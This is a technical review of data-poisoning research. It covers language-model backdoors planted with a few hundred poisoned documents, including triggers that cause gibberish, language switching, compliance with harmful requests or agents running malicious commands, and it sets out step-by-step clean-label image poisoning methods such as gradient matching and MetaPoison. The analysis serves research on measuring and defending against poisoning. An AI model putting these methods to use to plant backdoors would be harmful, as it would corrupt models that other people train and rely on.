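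The attack was a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers measured success with *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict, rather than with an ASR. For 300 test prompts, they compared the perplexity of the text that a model wrote with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

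With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The attack worked just as well on the largest model, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

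"Near-constant" is a fairly loose finding. The researchers tried only three counts, so the number needed could have doubled from one model size to another, say from 110 to 240, without changing which runs succeeded. There is some support for the finding in how training progressed, since models of different sizes acquired the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisons, most clearly in the runs with 500. In most runs, the larger models were also trained on more data. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution by clean text.

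To test a wider range of poisoning rates, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from its halfway point. They used a different backdoor, which switches the output from English to German, and measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered texts that switch. Poisoning rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent gave similar ASRs once the model had seen the same number of poisoned samples. But when they put more poisoned samples into each *batch*, the group of samples used for a single update, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total. They suspect that the model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

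In one experiment, they also varied the timing of the poison, inserting fully poisoned batches about a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, halfway through, and almost at the end. About four batches, or roughly 4,100 samples, were enough each time. This is far more than 250, so the constant number can vary with the backdoor and the arrangement of the data.

The order of the samples mattered more in *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. When the poisoned samples were scattered at random, the attack needed about as many of them in a dataset of 100,000 samples as in one of 1,000. When they all came first, enough clean training afterwards nearly erased the backdoor. When they all came last, the attack worked with about 100 of them but not with 20.

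For the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the results:

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of fine-tuning samples and $\beta$ the number of poisons. Solving for $\beta$ shows that the number needed for a given ASR grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$. For an ASR of 80 per cent, the formula gives about 32 poisons when $n$ is 1,000 and about 37 when it is 100,000. The observed numbers were higher, between 50 and 90, so the formula predicts the trend better than the level. The learning rate had a much larger effect. With $n$ fixed at 1,000, lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisons needed from 20 to 90. A count from one paper therefore doesn't carry over to a victim model trained differently.

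### What the language-model result does not measure

Souly and colleagues studied backdoors, not attacks on a single unmodified sample. Their result bears on how researchers should report a poison budget, but it is not evidence that 250 poisons, or any other fixed number, will change the label of one chosen image.

Extra clean data may weaken attacks on unmodified targets more than it weakens backdoors. A rare trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so extra clean text does little to contradict what the model learns about it from the poisons. An unmodified target resembles the clean samples of its own class, and a larger dataset contains more of these samples to counteract the poisons. This explanation would fit both the constant number of poisons that backdoors need and the drop in convex polytope's success on larger datasets, but it remains a guess until someone tests both attacks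 on the same data.

A follow-up study, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), supports counting samples but not the number 250. It ran 161 fine-tuning experiments with a different backdoor, and none succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder attack, in which a model working as an agent on a user's computer had to run a malicious command even after all its later, clean training. At the end of that training, the attack's success rate was zero with 250 poisoned documents at all three model sizes. With 2,500 it reached 1.4 per cent on a 4-billion-parameter model, even though Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the command. With 50,000 it reached 20.8 per cent on a 1.7-billion-parameter model but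 only 0.8 per cent on the 4-billion one, which had trained on two and a half times as much text.

That last pair is only weak evidence against a constant count, because each figure comes from one training run, and at a higher poisoning rate the same attack on the 4-billion model ranged from 3.8 to 20 per cent across three seeds. The safer conclusion is that 250 documents can be enough for gibberish and far too few for a more complex behaviour. Souly and colleagues had left the question of more complex behaviours open, and two of them, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, also co-wrote the newer paper.

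The percentage of poisoned data may still be the natural unit for measuring attacks that damage a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that perplexity on clean text rises roughly as a power of the poisoning rate, but the exponent changed with model size and training length.

### Replacing clean samples or adding to them

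Poisons make up nearly the same share of a dataset as large as CIFAR-10 whether they replace clean samples or are added to them. If $k$ poisons go into a dataset that starts with $n$ clean samples, their share is $k/n$ with replacement and $k/(n+k)$ with addition.

The difference is larger in a small dataset, and larger still within one class. In the earlier example of 250 poisons and 2,500 images, replacing clean images makes the poisons 10 per cent of the data and leaves no clean images in the poison class. Adding the poisons instead makes them 9.1 per cent of the data and leaves 250 clean images in that class. An attacker who adds poisons would need 278 to reach 10 per cent, and would still be competing with every clean image. A budget of "250 poisons" or "about 10%" could describe either case.

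Real attackers may add to the data by posting new pictures or comments, or they may buy an expired web domain that a dataset links to and replace what used to be there.

### How much an attacker can control

Schwarzschild and colleagues ran a small test to estimate a realistic budget. They searched Google Images for each of CIFAR-10's ten class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the most common source. The count was 14 for dogs and 5 for frogs, and averaged about 8 across the ten classes. They concluded that 25 poisons in a class of 250 images is already a large budget.

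That limit applies to a single class, and it is much tighter as a share of the whole dataset. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an attacker who controlled 10 per cent of one class would control only 0.01 per cent of the data. Even poisoning the entire class would not use up a budget of 1 per cent, because the class is only about 0.1 per cent of the dataset. The search test has an obvious weakness, because it treats each source as one possible attacker, although one person can post to many sites and many people can post to one.

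*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites a later study of web-scale datasets by Carlini and colleagues (2023), which found that an attacker could poison 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M for about 60 dollars. This is the same percentage as in the ImageNet example, but it amounts to about 40,000 images rather than roughly 130.

According to Souly and colleagues, the same 2023 study found that an attacker could potentially manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27 per cent of DOLMA, a common pretraining dataset. That share is some 1,700 times larger than the share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data that 250 documents made up. Access to enough text therefore doesn't look like the main obstacle to a simple backdoor.

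Developers filter and deduplicate the data they collect, so poison that an attacker posts may not reach the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, criticise earlier work for ignoring this step. They estimate whether poison posted through public discussion interfaces would still be present after web crawling and data curation. A realistic budget should count only the poisons that reach the training set.

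### The figures a report needs

A usable description of a budget includes the number of poisons, their share of the training data and of the poison class, the size of the dataset, and whether the poisons replaced clean samples or were added to them. For example, the budget in the last row of the 2021 test was 500 poisons, which replaced their base images and made up 1 per cent of the 50,000 training images and 10 per cent of the poison class. For text, the description needs the number of tokens as well as the number of documents, because documents vary in length.

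If an attacker has several targets, researchers must also state whether the budget is per target or in total. Comparing an attack with certified defences requires the number of poisoned samples, because the defences' guarantees hold only up to a stated number. Extra poisons may help much more on easy targets than on hard ones, so a success rate at one budget doesn't show how much the attacker would gain from a larger one.

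## Gradient matching: one attack with several success rates

*Witches' Brew*, by Geiping and colleagues, introduced gradient matching, which has at least three published success rates on what looks like the same test. In each case, the attacker altered 1 per cent of the training images, and the victim was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded in 90 per cent of trials in the original paper, 45 per cent in the benchmark that Schwarzschild and colleagues published in 2021, and 78.94 per cent in tests by Xu and colleagues. The share of altered images was the same in all three, so the difference must come from something else in the tests.

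### How the attack works

At each training step, a network's parameters move a small distance in the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss, which is the direction that raises the loss fastest. The attacker can't add the mislabelled target to the training data, so she changes clean images of the poison class until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled target's gradient.

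Write $g_t$ for the gradient of the mislabelled target and $g_p$ for the summed gradient of $k$ poisons, each of them a base image $x_i$ plus a pixel change $\Delta_i$:

$$g_t=\nabla_w\,\ell\big((x_t,y_p);w\big),\qquad g_p(\Delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_w\,\ell\big((x_i+\Delta_i,\,y_p);w\big)$$

The attacker looks for the pixel changes that minimise

$$B(\Delta)=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\;g_p(\Delta)\rangle}{\|g_t\|\;\|g_p(\Delta)\|}$$

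while no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed, so $B$ runs from 0 (perfect alignment) to 2. A small training step of size $\alpha$ along the poisons' gradient changes the target's loss by about $-\alpha\langle g_t,g_p\rangle$. Whenever the cosine is positive, fitting the poisons therefore also moves the target towards the poison class.

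The attack has five steps:

1. Take one network that has already trained on clean data, keep its parameters $w$ fixed, and compute $g_t$.
2. Pick $k$ training images from the poison class and give each a random pixel change within the radius.
3. Randomly shift, crop and perhaps flip each poison, then compute $B$.
4. Adjust the pixels to lower $B$ and cut back any change that exceeds the radius. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they have run 250 times.
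5. Start again from new random changes, eight times in all, and keep the set of poisons with the lowest $B$.

The gradient matching objective covers the parameters of every layer, whereas feature collision works only on the features that reach the last layer. To isolate this difference, Geiping and colleagues kept the rest of their procedure and swapped in the objectives of the older attacks. Against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, gradient matching succeeded 90 per cent of the time, bullseye polytope 3.75 per cent and feature collision 1.25 per cent. Against a six-layer network, with a radius of 32, the figures were 86, 79 and 53 per cent. Tests on the smaller network alone would have shown only a modest improvement over bullseye polytope.

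Geiping and colleagues also prove that if the gradient of the whole training set stays aligned with $g_t$, and the training steps are small enough, the target's loss falls at every step and its gradient tends to zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the loss falls far enough to change the label. Its main assumption is also strong, because the attacker aligns the gradients for one set of parameters and the victim starts training from different random ones. The evidence that alignment carries over to the victim's training is experimental. The average alignment stayed positive throughout training in a poisoned ResNet-18, but soon turned negative in a clean one.

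### The mislabelled target as an upper reference

Geiping and colleagues motivate the attack by noting that an unconstrained attacker would insert the mislabelled target itself. This would also be a useful control, because $k$ copies of the mislabelled target give $g_p = k\,g_t$, so $B$ is zero whatever the parameters are. Clean-label poisons can only approximate this, because the radius keeps them close to their base images.

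A tester could therefore train some victim models on data that includes the mislabelled target and record how often they assign it the poison class. If they often fail to learn that example, a low success rate for a clean-label attack is weak evidence about the attack's strength. If they nearly always learn it, the gap between the two success rates shows how much the requirement to keep labels correct reduces the attacker's success. The tester would have to report the number of copies of the target, because one copy among 50,000 images influences training much less than 500 well-aligned poisons, so its success rate isn't a strict upper limit on theirs. Using 500 copies would match the budget but would probably succeed almost every time. Geiping and colleagues report no success rate for this control.

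### What augmentation, restarts and ensembles add

The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on who uses the random crops and flips in step 3. The attack succeeded every time when neither the attacker nor the victim used them, 32.5 per cent of the time when only the victim did, and 91.25 per cent of the time when both did. Victims ordinarily use them, so a test that left them out of the attack would have made it look about a third as strong.

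Using an *ensemble* of several clean networks, like the substitute models in convex polytope, also helps poisons work on unfamiliar networks, but it takes more computation than augmentation. An ensemble of eight networks without augmented poisons reached 78.75 per cent. Geiping and colleagues conclude that augmentation can replace the ensemble, but their table lists the victim in the ensemble test as training without augmentation. If that entry is right, the ensemble did worse than a single network in the same conditions, so the entry may be a mistake.

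Restarts help because some random starting points lead to better-aligned poisons than others, and the attacker can compare the poisons by $B$ without training a victim. More restarts raised the success rate even with a single network. Cutting each run from 250 optimisation steps to 50 more than halved the success rate, to 40 per cent, so a tester who shortens the runs to save computing time can underestimate the attack.

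Matching the size of the gradients as well as their direction lowered success to 61 per cent on a standard ResNet-18, but it worked better than matching direction alone (cosine similarity) on versions less than a quarter as wide.

### The original tests

The 90 per cent success rate on CIFAR-10 comes from the usual ten random targets, with eight victim models each. The perturbation radius was 16, and the victims trained for 40 epochs with augmentation and SGD. Geiping and colleagues tuned the attack on other random cases, which guards against tuning it to these ten. The victims' accuracy on other images stayed at about 92 per cent, the same as for clean models. When the attack used the same 500 poisons for two targets, the victims assigned each target to its poison class 65 per cent of the time. With four targets, the rate was 36 per cent.

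On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, the attacker used public pre-trained networks instead of training her own. With a budget of 0.05 per cent and a radius of 8, the attack succeeded 80 per cent of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. This rate comes from only ten trials, one victim for each of ten targets, so its standard error is about 13 points. Because one class makes up only about 0.1 per cent of ImageNet, even this small budget meant altering roughly half the images in the poison class. Several of the other ImageNet tests used a budget of 0.1 per cent, which meant altering nearly all of them.

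### MetaPoison: simulating the victim's training

MetaPoison, which Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, presented a few months earlier, was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. It stays closer to the attacker's original problem. She simulates two steps of the victim's training, measures the target's loss afterwards, and traces it back through both steps to the pixels of each poison:

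$$w_1=w_0-\alpha\nabla_w\ell(D_{tr};w_0),\qquad w_2=w_1-\alpha\nabla_w\ell(D_{tr};w_1),$$

$$x_p\leftarrow x_p-\beta\,\nabla_{x_p}\ell\big((x_t,y_p);w_2\big)$$

$w_2$ depends on the poisons' pixels because the training set $D_{tr}$ contains the poisons. Poisons made this way on one network fit that network's current weights and have little effect on other networks. The attacker therefore averages over 24 networks at different stages of training. After each of 60 updates to the poisons, every network trains for one more epoch, and any network that has reached the last stage restarts from new random weights.

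For their main tests, Huang and colleagues reused the class pairs from the feature collision paper by Shafahi and colleagues, poisoning dog images to target birds and frog images to target airplanes. They took the first ten test images of each target class and trained six victim models per image. With a budget of 1 per cent, the success rate was between 40 and 90 per cent for every pair and architecture. The radius was 8, but the attacker could also shift the colours slightly, which gave her more freedom than a radius of 8 usually does.

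Unlike the earlier papers, this one includes a check on whether the chosen class pairs were typical. Huang and colleagues ran the attack on every pair of classes, using a tenth of CIFAR-10 to save time, and found both chosen pairs about average. They used only five targets per pair and two victims per target, which is enough to show that the chosen pairs were not extreme cases but too few to rank the pairs. They also found that the success rate varied widely from one airplane image to the next, and concluded that the particular image mattered more than the pair.

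In the later comparison by Geiping and colleagues, MetaPoison succeeded 42.5 per cent of the time against a ResNet-18, less than half the rate of gradient matching. All five people who wrote the MetaPoison paper also co-wrote the comparison, so they knew how to run the older attack. But they tested it with a radius of 16 and acknowledge that its settings had been chosen for a radius of 8 plus colour shifts. The victim models also used augmentation, which was off by default in the MetaPoison tests. A well-tuned version may therefore have succeeded somewhat more often.

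Both teams also tested their attacks on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains models on uploaded data by an undisclosed method. Huang and colleagues uploaded poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and trained 20 models, two for each of ten birds. With a budget of 0.5 per cent, more than 15 per cent of the models labelled the bird as a dog. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet with a radius of 32 and trained five models, all for the same picture of an otter. One of the five labelled it as a Labrador. They call the attack "measurably effective" partly because "Labrador" was among every model's top five predictions, but by the usual definition the attack succeeded on one model in five. The tests show that each attack can work on a commercial system whose training method is unknown, but they are too small and too different to show which works better.

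### Why 45 per cent and 78.94 per cent differ

The table lists the settings behind the three success rates on ResNet-18.

| Setting | Geiping and colleagues | Schwarzschild and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 45% | 78.94% |
| Perturbation radius | 16 | 8 | not stated |
| Victim's training | 40 epochs | 200 epochs | 40 epochs |
| Targets | 10 at random | 100 at random | first 100 airplanes in the test set |
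| Poison classes per target | one at random | one at random | all nine |
| Victims per poisoned dataset | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Networks used to make the poisons | 1 | 1 | not stated |
| Restarts | 8 | not stated | not stated |
| Screening out clean-model errors | not mentioned | not mentioned | mentioned only for a later analysis |

Chance cannot explain the 34-point gap. The standard error is 5 points for the 45 per cent rate and at most about 4 points for the 78.94 per cent rate, even if all 72 results for each airplane had been identical. A faulty rerun of the attack is also an unlikely explanation, because Geiping and colleagues got the same 45 per cent when they ran gradient matching under the benchmark's rules.

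Several of the differences in the table affect only the precision of the result. In the long run, the average success rate is the same whether a test tries all nine poison classes or draws one at random, and whether it trains eight victims or one. Without screening, the score includes the no-attack baseline, but each airplane that a clean model mislabels has only one wrong label, so it counts as a success for only one of the nine poison classes. If clean models mislabel about 8 per cent of airplanes, this adds less than 1 percentage point to the score.

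Choosing airplanes as targets probably lowered the higher score. When Xu and colleagues attacked 100 selected targets from each class, airplanes were the hardest to poison. The success rate for airplanes was 57 per cent with the least successful poison class and 74 per cent with the most successful, compared with 92 and 99 per cent for cats. With targets from every class, as in the benchmark, the average would probably have been above 78.94 per cent, which makes the gap harder to explain.

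An ensemble could account for only part of the difference. Under the benchmark's rules, Geiping and colleagues raised the attack's score on ResNet-18 from 45 to 55 per cent by using an ensemble of four networks. A mixed ensemble of six scored 49 per cent.

The remaining differences are the radius and the length of training. Geiping and colleagues describe a radius of 8 as the more difficult setting, and their success rate fell from 90 to 45 per cent when they moved from their test to the benchmark. However, the targets also changed, and perhaps the number of epochs did too, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the radius. No source varies the number of epochs alone. Huang and colleagues tracked the target's loss over 200 epochs for one bird and found that it levelled off after an early change, which is weak evidence that the extra epochs matter little.

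Xu and colleagues don't report the radius they used, so it is unclear how much the radius explains. They say they use the attacks in the 2021 benchmark, which would suggest 8, but they also link to the original code for gradient matching and train for 40 epochs, as in the original paper. With a radius of 16, their test would closely resemble the original one, and the harder airplanes could explain why they got 79 per cent instead of 90. With a radius of 8, most of the gap would have to come from the shorter training or from something else they don't report. A radius of 16 seems more likely, but this is a guess.

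Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested gradient matching on two other victims, with success rates of 25 per cent on MobileNetV2 and 8 per cent on VGG11. These scores measure how well the poisons transfer to an unfamiliar architecture, because the attacker made them all on a ResNet-18. When Geiping and colleagues made the poisons using two networks of each of the three types, success on VGG11 rose from 8 to 35 per cent. The low score therefore came largely from the attacker's choice of network, not from any special resistance in VGG11. The same attack with one network scored 36 per cent on MobileNetV2 in their run and 25 per cent in the benchmark, but this difference is less than two standard errors and may be chance.

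### How cost shapes the tests

Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison needs 8,893 passes through the data. For each of 24 networks and 60 updates, they count two simulated steps and one ordinary one, each requiring about as much compute as a full pass, and double the total to account for backpropagation. This gives 8,640 passes, and preparing the networks adds 253. (The sum they print for the preparation actually comes to 276, a negligible difference.) Huang and colleagues had given a lower figure of 5,760 passes because they left out the ordinary steps and the preparation. They estimated that 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 take about six GPU-hours.

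Geiping and colleagues estimate that one MetaPoison attack on ImageNet would take more than 500 GPU-days, and they report less than four GPU-hours for gradient matching. Attacking ten targets with MetaPoison would take more than 13 years on a single GPU. This makes MetaPoison impractical to test on ImageNet, so its lack of an ImageNet score is not evidence that it would fail there.

Computing time also decided which attacks Xu and colleagues included. They left out convex polytope because one attack took more than an hour on their hardware, compared with about 100 seconds for bullseye polytope and 40 seconds for feature collision. At those speeds, 9,000 attacks would take more than a year of GPU time with convex polytope, about ten days with bullseye polytope and about four days with feature collision. The omission probably matters little, because bullseye polytope is a faster attack built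 on the same idea. They did accept runs of up to an hour and 40 minutes for gradient matching, the attack they most wanted to study.

Even when an attack takes little compute, testing it requires training victim models, which can limit the size of the test. Schwarzschild and colleagues cut the number of trials from 100 to 25, doubling the standard error, when they trained victims from scratch on TinyImageNet, a larger dataset. On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues used only one victim per target and no ensembles.

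The compute an attack needs affects whether it is better to test more targets or train more victims. With MetaPoison, another victim for an existing target takes 200 epochs and a new target takes almost 9,000, so it makes sense to train several victims for each of a few targets. Gradient matching needs far less compute for a new target. Eight restarts of 250 steps on 500 poisons process about a million images, the equivalent of 20 epochs on CIFAR-10. Each pass takes more compute than an ordinary one, but making the poisons probably still takes no more than training one or two victims. With the compute needed for ten targets with eight victims each, Geiping and colleagues could have tested roughly 40 targets with one victim each. This would probably have given a more reliable average, because success varies so much from image to image. They recommend that later studies draw new targets, and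 more of them where computing power allows, so that researchers don't end up tuning their attacks to the same ten images.

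## Easy and hard targets: the 2025–2026 study of single test samples

Xu and colleagues measured an average success rate of 78.94 per cent for gradient matching over 900 pairs, each combining one of 100 airplane images with one of nine poison classes. The attack succeeded on all eight victim models in 58.67 per cent of the pairs, and on three or fewer in 17.44 per cent. In the remaining 23.89 per cent, it succeeded on four to seven.

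Chance alone would not spread the results this widely. If every pair had the same 78.94 per cent chance of success with each victim, about 15 per cent of the pairs would succeed all eight times, and about 1 per cent would succeed three times or fewer. Some of the spread may come from the poisons, because all eight victims for a pair apparently trained on the same poison set, and one set can work better than another. But Xu and colleagues suspected that some targets were easier to attack than others, and they looked for a way to identify them without running the attacks. They first published the study, *Not All Samples Are Equal*, in September 2025 and revised it a year later.

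### Scoring a target from clean training

Their hypothesis is that an image which is easy to classify is hard to poison. For a linear classifier this is natural, since an image close to the decision boundary changes its label when the boundary moves a little. A deep network offers no such simple distance. They therefore count how often networks label the image correctly in the course of ordinary training on clean data. Train $M$ networks from different random weights for $N$ epochs each, and check the target's label after every epoch. The *ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA) is the share of correct labels:

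$$\text{EPA}=\frac{\#\{(m,n):\ f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\}}{M\,N}$$

Here $f_{m,n}(x_t)$ is the label that network $m$ gives the target after epoch $n$, $y_t$ is the true label, and $\#$ denotes the number of checks in which the two labels agree. In an invented example, the target is a picture of an airplane, and two networks train for five epochs.

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
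| Network A | bird | airplane | airplane | airplane | airplane |
| Network B | bird | ship | bird | airplane | airplane |

Six of the ten labels are correct, so the EPA is 0.6. Both networks label the picture correctly at the end of training, so a tester who looked only at the finished networks could not distinguish it from a picture that both networks had labelled correctly since the first epoch.

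One set of training runs gives the EPA of every test image at once. (The scores that Xu and colleagues print for single images fit 20 networks trained for 40 epochs each.) But EPA requires the true label, which may not exist for the images a deployed model will see. They therefore propose a substitute, the *dominant prediction score* (DPS), which uses whichever label the networks gave most often:

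$$\text{DPS}=\max_{y}\ \frac{\#\{(m,n):\ f_{m,n}(x_t)=y\}}{M\,N}$$

In the example, "airplane" is the most frequent label, so the DPS is also 0.6. The two scores differ when the networks consistently choose the same wrong label. If they called the picture a bird nine times and an airplane once, its EPA would be 0.1 and its DPS 0.9, so DPS would make a very easy target look hard. EPA can never exceed DPS, so only a high DPS can mislead in this way. This was rare among the 2,000 images with the highest DPS, where the most frequent label was correct for 1,991. Across all 10,000 test images, the most frequent label was wrong for almost one in five.

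### Airplanes at 47 and 94 per cent

For the main experiment, Xu and colleagues took the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. They ran gradient matching on each image with each of the nine poison classes, and trained eight victim models from scratch for every combination of image and poison class, for 72,000 runs in total. The high-EPA images were harder to poison in every class. For airplanes, the attack succeeded in 47.28 per cent of runs on the high-EPA images and 93.83 per cent on the low-EPA ones. The average for the first 100 airplanes, 78.94 per cent, is about 32 points too high for the high-EPA images and 15 points too low for the low-EPA ones.

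Single images can differ even more. Xu and colleagues show three pictures of cars. The attack succeeded in 98.61 per cent of runs on the car with an EPA of 0.0275, 90.28 per cent on the one with an EPA of 0.6775, and 22.22 per cent on the one with an EPA of 0.9988. The success rate therefore fell by about 8 percentage points between the lowest EPA and the middle one, and by about 68 between the middle and the highest. If these cars are typical, the images that are hard to attack are mostly those that networks recognise almost from the start of training.

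The comparison is flawed, though, because low-EPA images are by definition the ones that clean models often get wrong. Clean networks labelled the third car correctly in fewer than 3 per cent of checks, so they would usually mislabel it without an attack. For one of the nine poison classes, that error would count as a successful attack. Xu and colleagues mention screening out the 1,135 pairs of this kind only for their analysis of the companion measures described below, not for the 47.28 and 93.83 per cent figures or the 900 pairs at the start.

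One clean model cannot account for all 1,135 pairs, because it gives each of the 1,000 targets a single label and so can match the poison class in at most 1,000 pairs. Xu and colleagues must have pooled the predictions of several clean models, so in some of the pairs only some of the models made the error.

These pairs could have inflated the low-EPA result by only a limited amount. Suppose all 1,135 were in the low-EPA group, making up a quarter of its 4,500 pairs, and the attack succeeded in every run on them. If airplanes had their average share, dropping these pairs would lower the result from 93.83 per cent to about 92 per cent.

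Subtracting the no-attack baseline is a harsher correction. Without poison, a victim would match at most one of the nine poison classes, or 11.1 per cent of pairs, so the attack raised the success rate on low-EPA airplanes by at least 82.7 points. The baseline for high-EPA airplanes is close to zero, so the gap between the groups shrinks from 46.6 points to at least about 35. The missing screening makes the low-EPA figure less exact but cannot explain the gap.

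### Other victims and attacks

The table gives success rates, in per cent, for the two groups in the other settings that Xu and colleagues tested. As in the 2021 benchmark, the transfer-learning victim used frozen features learned from CIFAR-100, and its final layer was trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images.

| Victim and poison class | Attack | High EPA | Low EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | Feature collision | 1.2 | 28.4 |
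| Transfer learning | Bullseye polytope | 49.8 | 94.7 |
| VGG-13, "car" | Gradient matching | 9.4 | 100 |
| VGG-13, "car" | Bullseye polytope | 0 | 68.8 |
| VGG-13, "bird" | Gradient matching | 21.9 | 100 |
| VGG-13, "bird" | Bullseye polytope | 0 | 65.6 |
| TinyImageNet, class 1 | Gradient matching | 65.6 | 25.0 |
| TinyImageNet, class 1 | Bullseye polytope | 71.9 | 34.4 |
| TinyImageNet, class 2 | Gradient matching | 78.1 | 53.1 |
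| TinyImageNet, class 2 | Bullseye polytope | 59.4 | 75.0 |

The transfer-learning results are the clearest evidence in the study because, in those experiments, Xu and colleagues kept only targets that every clean model labelled correctly at the end of training. Bullseye polytope still succeeded almost twice as often on the low-EPA targets, and errors by the fully trained clean models can't explain that difference.

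The VGG-13 figures are more dramatic but weaker evidence. They are all multiples of one in 32, which, together with the published spreads, is consistent with four targets per group and eight victims per target. The tests used one poison class at a time, so the limit of 11.1 per cent doesn't apply, and a clean VGG-13 might have labelled some low-EPA targets as cars or birds anyway. Clean errors can't explain all of the reported success, at least if both poison classes were tried on the same targets, because bullseye polytope's two rates add up to 134 per cent and a clean network can't label the same image both "car" and "bird".

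On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, the low-EPA targets were harder to poison than the high-EPA ones in three of the four comparisons, the reverse of the expected order. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting. They argue that with so few images per class, the networks' predictions during training are noisy and carry little information about the target. That may be right, but each group also seems to have contained only four targets, and success rates within a group varied so much that the reversal could be due to chance. The results give no reason to rely on EPA outside CIFAR-10.

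### What more poisons can buy

EPA does not account for the poison budget, though its usefulness depends on that budget. Xu and colleagues tested this on dogs, which are easy to poison, using ten high-EPA and ten low-EPA targets. At the customary budget of 1 per cent, the success rate was 96.3 per cent for the high-EPA targets and 98.8 per cent for the low-EPA ones, so a tester who used only that budget would have concluded that all dogs are equally vulnerable. At 0.25 per cent, the rates were 58.8 per cent for high-EPA targets and 95.0 per cent for low-EPA ones. At 0.1 per cent, which is 50 poisons, they were 26.3 and 66.2 per cent.

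The researchers separately tested ten of the hardest and ten of the easiest targets in CIFAR-10, raising the budget for the hard targets and lowering it for the easy ones. Success on the hard targets rose from 63.8 per cent at a budget of 1 per cent to 77.5 per cent at 2 per cent, then fell to 72.5 per cent at 5 per cent. Success on the easy targets was 70 per cent at a budget of only 0.1 per cent. The attacker therefore needed about 50 poisons to succeed on easy targets roughly as often as on hard targets with 2,500 poisons, which is half of the poison class.

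Xu and colleagues conclude that difficulty is largely intrinsic to the target. The flat stretch between 2 and 5 per cent could also be a limit of gradient matching, which has to optimise 2,500 images at once. Another attack might make better use of those images. Separating the two explanations would require running a different attack on the same targets at the same budgets.

### Final confidence, and targets drawn at random

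Computing EPA means training many networks and checking them after every epoch. It would take far less computation to use one finished network's *confidence*, the probability that it assigns to the target's true label. Xu and colleagues tried this on airplanes with "bird" as the poison class. They compared high-EPA airplanes with a lower-EPA group that included only images with a confidence above 0.98.

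The attack succeeded 46.8 per cent of the time on the high-EPA group and 90.5 per cent of the time on the lower-EPA group. Average EPA was higher for the group that was harder to poison (0.9955 against 0.9249), although the difference was small. Average confidence was slightly higher for the group that was easier to poison (0.9999 against 0.9985), so ranking by confidence would have put the groups in the wrong order. A trained model can therefore assign almost full confidence to an image that is easy to poison.

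This result doesn't rule out confidence as a useful predictor in general, because the comparison covers one pair of classes and the researchers had chosen images with nearly equal confidence. In their transfer-learning tests, the probability that clean models gave to the *poison* class averaged 0.142 for targets where feature collision later succeeded and 0.012 for those where it failed. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed to Flip this Prediction?*, a 2023 study of text classifiers, found that confidence was correlated with the number of training examples whose removal would change a prediction, but that removing a small set overturned many high-confidence predictions.

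EPA predicts attack success much less well on ordinary targets than the main experiment suggests. On 200 airplanes drawn at random, its correlation with success was −0.144 for gradient matching and −0.511 for bullseye polytope, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. A straight-line fit on EPA therefore accounts for 2 per cent of the variation in success for gradient matching and 26 per cent for bullseye polytope. With 200 images, the true correlation for gradient matching could plausibly lie between about −0.28 and just below zero. The correlations for DPS were weaker, at −0.095 and −0.390.

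Xu and colleagues describe these correlations as confirmation because all four are negative, which is generous for gradient matching. The main experiment compared the two ends of the ranking, leaving out the 900 airplanes in between, and this makes any relationship look stronger than it is for a typical image. The three cars suggest another reason for the weak correlation. If success is close to 100 per cent over most of the range and drops only near an EPA of 1, most images in a random sample will be on the flat part of the curve, and a straight line will fit the whole curve badly. Either way, EPA can identify a group of images that are hard on average, but it predicts poorly whether gradient matching will work on a particular airplane.

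### Measures that depend on the poison class

EPA gives a target the same score whatever label the attacker wants, although the label affects the attack's success. Even after Xu and colleagues removed the 1,135 pairs, success ranged from 67 to 93 per cent on ships and from 60 to 84 per cent on birds, depending on the poison class. They propose two further measures to account for this effect.

The *poisoning distance* $\delta$ starts from the parameters $w_c$ of a clean model. Take a single training step towards giving the target the poison class, and ask how large the step must be before the label changes:

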